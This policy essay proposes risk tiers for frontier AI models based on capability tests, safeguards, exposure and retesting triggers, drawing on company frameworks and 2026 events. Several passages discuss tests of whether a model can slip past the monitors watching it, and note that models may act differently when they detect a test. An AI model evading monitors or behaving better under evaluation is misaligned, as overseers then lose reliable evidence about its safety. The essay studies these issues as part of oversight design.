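OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two capability levels. High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could open up new ones. Under the April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical analysis, notes that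 the framework covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but that it did not yet specify which safeguards a Critical model would need.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds critical capability levels and covers similar areas. The EU's code of practice requires providers to define their own risk tiers, mainly by capability, and to include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

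In August 2026, OpenAI applied its framework to an unreleased model called Astra. The company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on several days of internal tests and expert judgement, it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the model. It did not have to prove that Astra had the capability. Putting the burden of proof on the claim of safety is sensible, since a test can easily miss an ability and a mistake could do great harm.

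The companies can also change what happens when a model crosses a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that Anthropic originally committed to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. Since February 2026, the policy has listed what Anthropic plans to do by itself separately from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures unless others do too. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That is a fair reason for a company to want rules that bind everyone, but it also means that a regulator can't rely on a voluntary threshold to make a company pause.

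### Testing with a serious effort

A hazard test is informative only if the testers try hard to make the model succeed. They have to switch off refusals, give the model suitable tools, let it reason at length and allow many attempts. If outsiders will be able to fine-tune the model, the testers should fine-tune it too, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

A model that fails all 30 attempts at a hacking task could still have a true success rate of almost 10 per cent. At that rate, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have about an 86 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Thirty failures are therefore weak evidence of what a persistent attacker could do, and they do not show what the model could do with better software.

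METR (2024) describes a procedure for keeping avoidable failures out of the result. The evaluators first practise on a separate set of development tasks and try to fix whatever goes wrong. When a run of the real test fails for a fixable reason, such as a faulty tool, they can fix the problem and rerun the task, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success. For every run they count as a failure, they write down what happened and why. A third party can then read the transcripts and check that the remaining failures are due to the model.

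The most realistic tests measure what a person can do with the model's help. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes threat simulations in which novices work through a safe imitation of the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without. The difference in success rates estimates the model's contribution. These simulations measure the risk more directly than a multiple-choice exam does, but they need many participants. With 20 novices in each group, for example, 6 might succeed with the model and 2 without it. Even if the model made no difference, a gap at least that large in either direction would arise by chance about 24 per cent of the time.

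In its first policy, Anthropic tried to fix the amount of effort in advance, mentioning 1 per cent of compute for elicitation and a sixfold safety margin before a threshold. In October 2024 the company replaced these figures with a general requirement to match the effort it expects from potential attackers, because fixed methods can become outdated. The newer standard makes more sense, but outsiders can check whether Anthropic meets it only if the company reports what its testers did.

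### Safeguards and exposure

Capability tests show what a model could do if misused. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that whether people can misuse a system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on what safeguards the developer adds and how it tests them. A risk threshold is meant to account for both capabilities and safeguards on one scale, by limiting the probability of a harm of a given severity.

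Other industries already set limits on the probability of harm. Koessler and colleagues report that, in US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. For AI, a threshold might limit how much a model may raise the chance that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

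Suppose, for illustration, that 50 groups a year attempt a certain kind of attack, and that access to a model raises each group's chance of success by 0.04 percentage points. Without safeguards, the model adds about 2 successful attacks per 100 years. If safeguards stop 99 per cent of the help, it adds about 2 per 10,000 years. A limit of 1 added attack per 1,000 years would allow a company to offer the model through its own service, where the safeguards work, but not to publish the parameters, because attackers could then remove the safeguards.

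These estimates are sensitive to errors in their inputs. If the number of groups and the help each receives were both five times higher than estimated, the safeguarded model would add 5 attacks per 1,000 years, well over the limit. There is no long record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate either number, and Koessler and colleagues warn that a strict threshold would give companies a reason to produce low estimates. For these reasons, they would let risk estimates inform decisions about capability thresholds but not determine them. They consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

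A developer should have to show that its safeguards work. From April to September 2026, Anthropic ran public bug bounties that paid outsiders to find ways past its biological weapons filters. It compared their results with those of an automated system for the same task. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met its goal of having the system match or exceed the bounty hunters. This is useful evidence about one kind of safeguard, though the company judged its own success.

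Exposure also includes use inside the company. In late November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). But according to 机器之心's account of Kaplan's charts, staff were already using an unreleased model from November. It scored 186.3 on Anthropic's index, against 179.4 for the company's best public model. Rules that begin at release would not cover this model, even though it could help build its successors.

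A regulator could combine test results and exposure into four tiers:

| Tier | Which models belong in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic | The filter finds nothing | Keep records of training and report major changes |
| 2. Tested | The filter catches the model, but tests put it clearly below every hazard threshold | Report the results and test again when necessary |
| 3. Safeguarded | Testers can't rule out a High-type capability | Prove safeguards and security before wide use |
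| 4. Contained | Testers can't rule out a Critical-type capability, or the model belongs in tier 3 and the developer wants to publish its parameters or let it do research unsupervised | Protect the model during development; get outside approval for internal use; do not publish the parameters |

The tiers use OpenAI's two levels because those levels separate dangers that safeguards at release can handle from dangers that begin before release. A tier 3 model moves up if its parameters are published, because nobody can recall the copies. It also moves up if it does research unsupervised, because it may then influence later models and the evidence about their safety.

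### When to test again

Developers once used growth in effective compute to decide when to repeat their tests. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase, or after six months of accumulated post-training improvements. The earlier limit was three months, but Anthropic found that this led teams to test often rather than thoroughly. In the first version of its framework, also from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

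The timing depends on how fast methods improve. If a developer's training compute grows fourfold a year and its methods become three times as efficient each year, its effective compute grows twelvefold a year and reaches the fourfold trigger after about seven months. If its training compute stays constant, it reaches the trigger after about 15 months. A developer that badly underestimates its own efficiency gains would test far too late.

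A retesting trigger based only on pretraining would have missed the jump from GPT-4o to o1, because the two had the same pretraining loss. Requiring a full test every six months would have worked better. If OpenAI had fully tested GPT-4o at its release in May 2024, the next test would have been due in November, shortly before o1 came out.

Anthropic's current policy relies on judgement instead. Besides its regular risk reports, the company publishes an analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. For an unreleased model that its staff use, it has 30 days to publish one after deciding that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. This avoids the difficulty of calculating effective compute, but the company decides when the 30 days begin. The EU's code takes a middle course, with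 lighter tests at points that the provider sets in advance. These points can depend on time, training compute, inference compute, tools or access.

A regulator could require a full retest as soon as any of these happens:

- Effective compute grows fourfold, counting reinforcement learning.
- The model gains 5 points on the ECI, which once roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon.
- The developer adds an important tool or greatly extends the model's reasoning.
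- The developer wants to publish the parameters or let the model do research unsupervised.
- Six months pass while people are still using the model.

The last trigger catches improvements in software that other people write. It can also cover open models, since a public testing institute can download a copy and test it with the newest agent software. If the model has become dangerous, the institute can't withdraw it but can warn likely targets and apply a stricter standard to the next release.

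### Kaplan's four measures

Kaplan proposed different measures for deciding when developers should slow down. According to Faisal, Kaplan would score a model's general capability after post-training, test whether it can get past the monitors that watch for unsafe behaviour, and track how much AI is speeding up research on its successors. Auditors based inside the companies would check the figures.

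Unlike pretraining loss, the capability score is hard to worsen on purpose. According to 机器之心, a developer would have to weaken a product that customers pay for or lie about it. The score still can't replace hazard tests, because a model with an unremarkable average can be excellent at one dangerous task.

In a test of evasion, a model would attempt a forbidden side task while a monitor watched, and testers would count how often the model went undetected. The result would depend on the monitor as well as the model, so a developer could improve it by changing only the monitor. This makes the test a good way to measure whether a company can safely use a model internally, which no training figure can measure.

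The speed of research is harder to define precisely. Under Anthropic's policy, the threshold is met if progress doubles, meaning two years' normal progress happens in one, and AI is plausibly responsible for much of the increase. If training compute and efficiency each normally grow threefold a year, effective compute grows ninefold, so doubled progress means 81-fold growth in a year, not 18-fold.

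Different readings of the same scores can put a company on either side of that threshold. *Over eight months of progress in two* describes Anthropic's estimates after Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026. Growth on the company's index rose by a factor of 1.86 (from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year) if the faster trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, and by a factor of 4.28 (from 15.7 to 67.4) if it began with Opus 4.6. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's later estimate as roughly twofold, with a range from about 1.3 to 3. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the same METR study that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold, four days before the company announced that it had.

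Regulators should therefore act without waiting for a precise figure for how fast capabilities are rising. Anthropic has proposed publishing simpler measures alongside such a figure, including the share of research that AI performs and how well people oversee AI agents. These don't track the pace of progress, but auditors can check them against company records.

Some proposals would limit how a company uses its newest models for research. Amodei has suggested a waiting period after training. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that companies use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. It prefers a maximum level of risk that outside assessors would enforce, but says this needs more preparation. With a waiting period, an auditor only has to check a date, and testers have time to finish before a model starts to help build the next one.

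### The faults of evaluations

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. It also gives reasons to doubt that tests can reliably forecast what future models will be able to do or establish the risks from autonomous systems. These are strong objections to treating a passed test as proof of safety but weaker objections to using tests to assign tiers, because a regulator can leave a margin below each threshold and move a model up a tier when the evidence is unclear.

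Weak elicitation makes the problem worse. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, notes that improvements after pretraining make current test results hard to interpret and future ones hard to predict. Testers can fine-tune the model and try the best available software, but they can't test it with software developed later. Regular retests limit how long people rely on a misleading result.

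Tests also become less informative as models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's most recent review of models' ability to do AI research, reports that these abilities are getting harder to measure. When a model passes nearly everything, testers can't tell how far its ability exceeds what the test can measure. This is less of a problem for assigning tiers than for comparing the top models with each other, which a regulator needs to do much less often. If the test covered a dangerous ability, the model has shown that ability and belongs in a higher tier until someone produces evidence that it doesn't.

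A more basic limitation of capability testing is that full results arrive only after training, when the model can already be stolen. Developers can test partly trained models, but a sudden improvement may come late in training. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists abilities that change suddenly with scale among the limits of its own assessment. Strong security takes time to build, so developers have to decide whether to build it based on a forecast of the model's capabilities.

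The cost of testing matters most for small models. A $5 million testing programme would add less than 4 per cent to the roughly $140 million cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run. At the same prices, a 10^23 FLOP run costs about $140,000, so a $1 million test would cost seven times as much as the training. Requiring every small developer to pay for that would stop a lot of harmless research. A public institute could run the tests instead, or build cheap standard ones for each kind of specialised model.

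Companies also mostly test their own models, and they benefit greatly from a good result. Outside reviewers help if they can see enough. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a draft of Anthropic's internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages missing from the public version of the company's February 2026 report. Anthropic's policy bars outside reviewers from having a financial interest in the company, but it requires a full outside review only when a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and withholds important information. Anthropic has since announced plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Regular access of that kind would be much better than reading a finished report.

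Finally, models may behave differently when they detect a test, so a good result can make a model look safer than it will be in ordinary use.

The faults of capability tests are the best argument for keeping size and compute in the risk tiers. A regulator can use a developer's planned compute to decide when security must be ready and how many testers to book. Size and compute can also help expose a weak test. If a company trains a model with ten times the compute of its predecessor, using better methods, and the new model scores lower on a hacking test, the testers should suspect their own software before they conclude that the model is harmless. The lower score might still be right, perhaps because the training data changed, but the company should have to explain it.

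### Three models under two rules

The first of three hypothetical models is a very large closed model for writing and translation. Its developer filtered documents about biological weapons out of the training data and gave the model little reinforcement learning. The second is a mid-sized agent with heavy reinforcement learning on programming and research. Its developer wants to use it internally to run experiments without supervision. The third is a small DNA sequence model, which a university laboratory plans to publish.

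Under a simple compute rule, a model goes in the top tier above 10^26 FLOP, the middle tier above 10^25 and the bottom tier otherwise.

| | Large closed model | Mid-sized agent | Small biological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 400 billion | 30 billion | 7 billion |
| Training tokens | 50 trillion | 20 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Pretraining compute (6ND) | 1.2 × 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^24 | 8.4 × 10^22 |
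| Reinforcement learning compute | 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 | None |
| Tier by compute alone | Top | Bottom | Bottom |
| What the filter catches | Compute | ECI score, 4 points below the best | Biological data |
| Worst test result | Clearly below every threshold | High-type cyber capability | Testers can't rule out help to expert teams |
| Planned exposure | Monitored public service | Unsupervised internal research | Open parameters |
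| Tier by the combined rule | 2. Tested | 4. Contained | 4. Contained |

The large model's training compute is enough on its own to require testing. Filtering the training data works less well when a model can look things up, so the testers give it a search tool and fine-tune it on biology papers. It still falls clearly short of the biological threshold, and it performs poorly at hacking. The developer has to report the results and repeat the tests later, but the model needs no special safeguards. If search had restored the missing ability, the model would belong in tier 3, even though its parameter count and training compute would be unchanged.

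Training the agent took 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, including reinforcement learning, which is below the European threshold. Its general score triggers testing, during which it breaks into a well-defended practice network. That alone would put it in tier 3, where the developer could sell it through a monitored service with proven safeguards. The plan to use it for unsupervised research moves it to tier 4, so outsiders have to approve that use first. If the developer kept people in charge of each experiment, the agent could return to tier 3.

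The biological model used too little compute to reach even the threshold of 10^23 operations in the revoked US executive order, and nobody can give it a score on the ECI. Only the question about data flags it as a possible risk. Specialists find that it might help an expert team with a step that currently takes rare skill. Although they aren't certain, the rule bars the laboratory from publishing the parameters because it could never take them back. The laboratory could instead let approved researchers use the model on its own servers, which would put the model in tier 3. A model of the same size trained only on crop genes would probably be in tier 2, and the laboratory could publish it.

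The combined rule also makes mistakes. If the testers had given the agent clumsy tools, it might have failed the network test and been placed in tier 2. The compute rule would have put it in the bottom tier however well they tested it.

### The disclosures that would help most

To apply such a rule, a regulator needs some information that lists of parameters and training settings usually leave out:

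- **Compute at each stage.** The developer should separate pretraining, reinforcement learning and generated data, and name any stronger model it learned from. The company-wide logs that Dean and Larsen propose could supply much of this.
- **A general score for the finished system.** It should come with the reasoning limit, the tools and the number of attempts, since a score without them could describe several very different systems.
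- **Hazard results with the effort behind them.** Useful details include how long the testers worked, how many attempts they allowed, whether they fine-tuned the model and whether they switched off its safeguards. A failure after a month of fine-tuning is much more reassuring than a failure after an afternoon of prompting.
- **Specialised data.** The regulator needs to know whether the training data included biological sequences, what the developer filtered out and how it checked that the filter worked.
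- **Access and internal use.** The developer should say who can use the model, whether it plans to publish the parameters, and how much research the model does without a person checking it.
- **Tests of the safeguards.** These should show how often attackers got past them, how much effort that took and who the attackers were.
- **Changes since the last full test.** A short record of new training, tools and reasoning limits would show whether the old results still apply. For the jump from GPT-4o to o3, it would have been far more informative than another copy of the model's parameter count.
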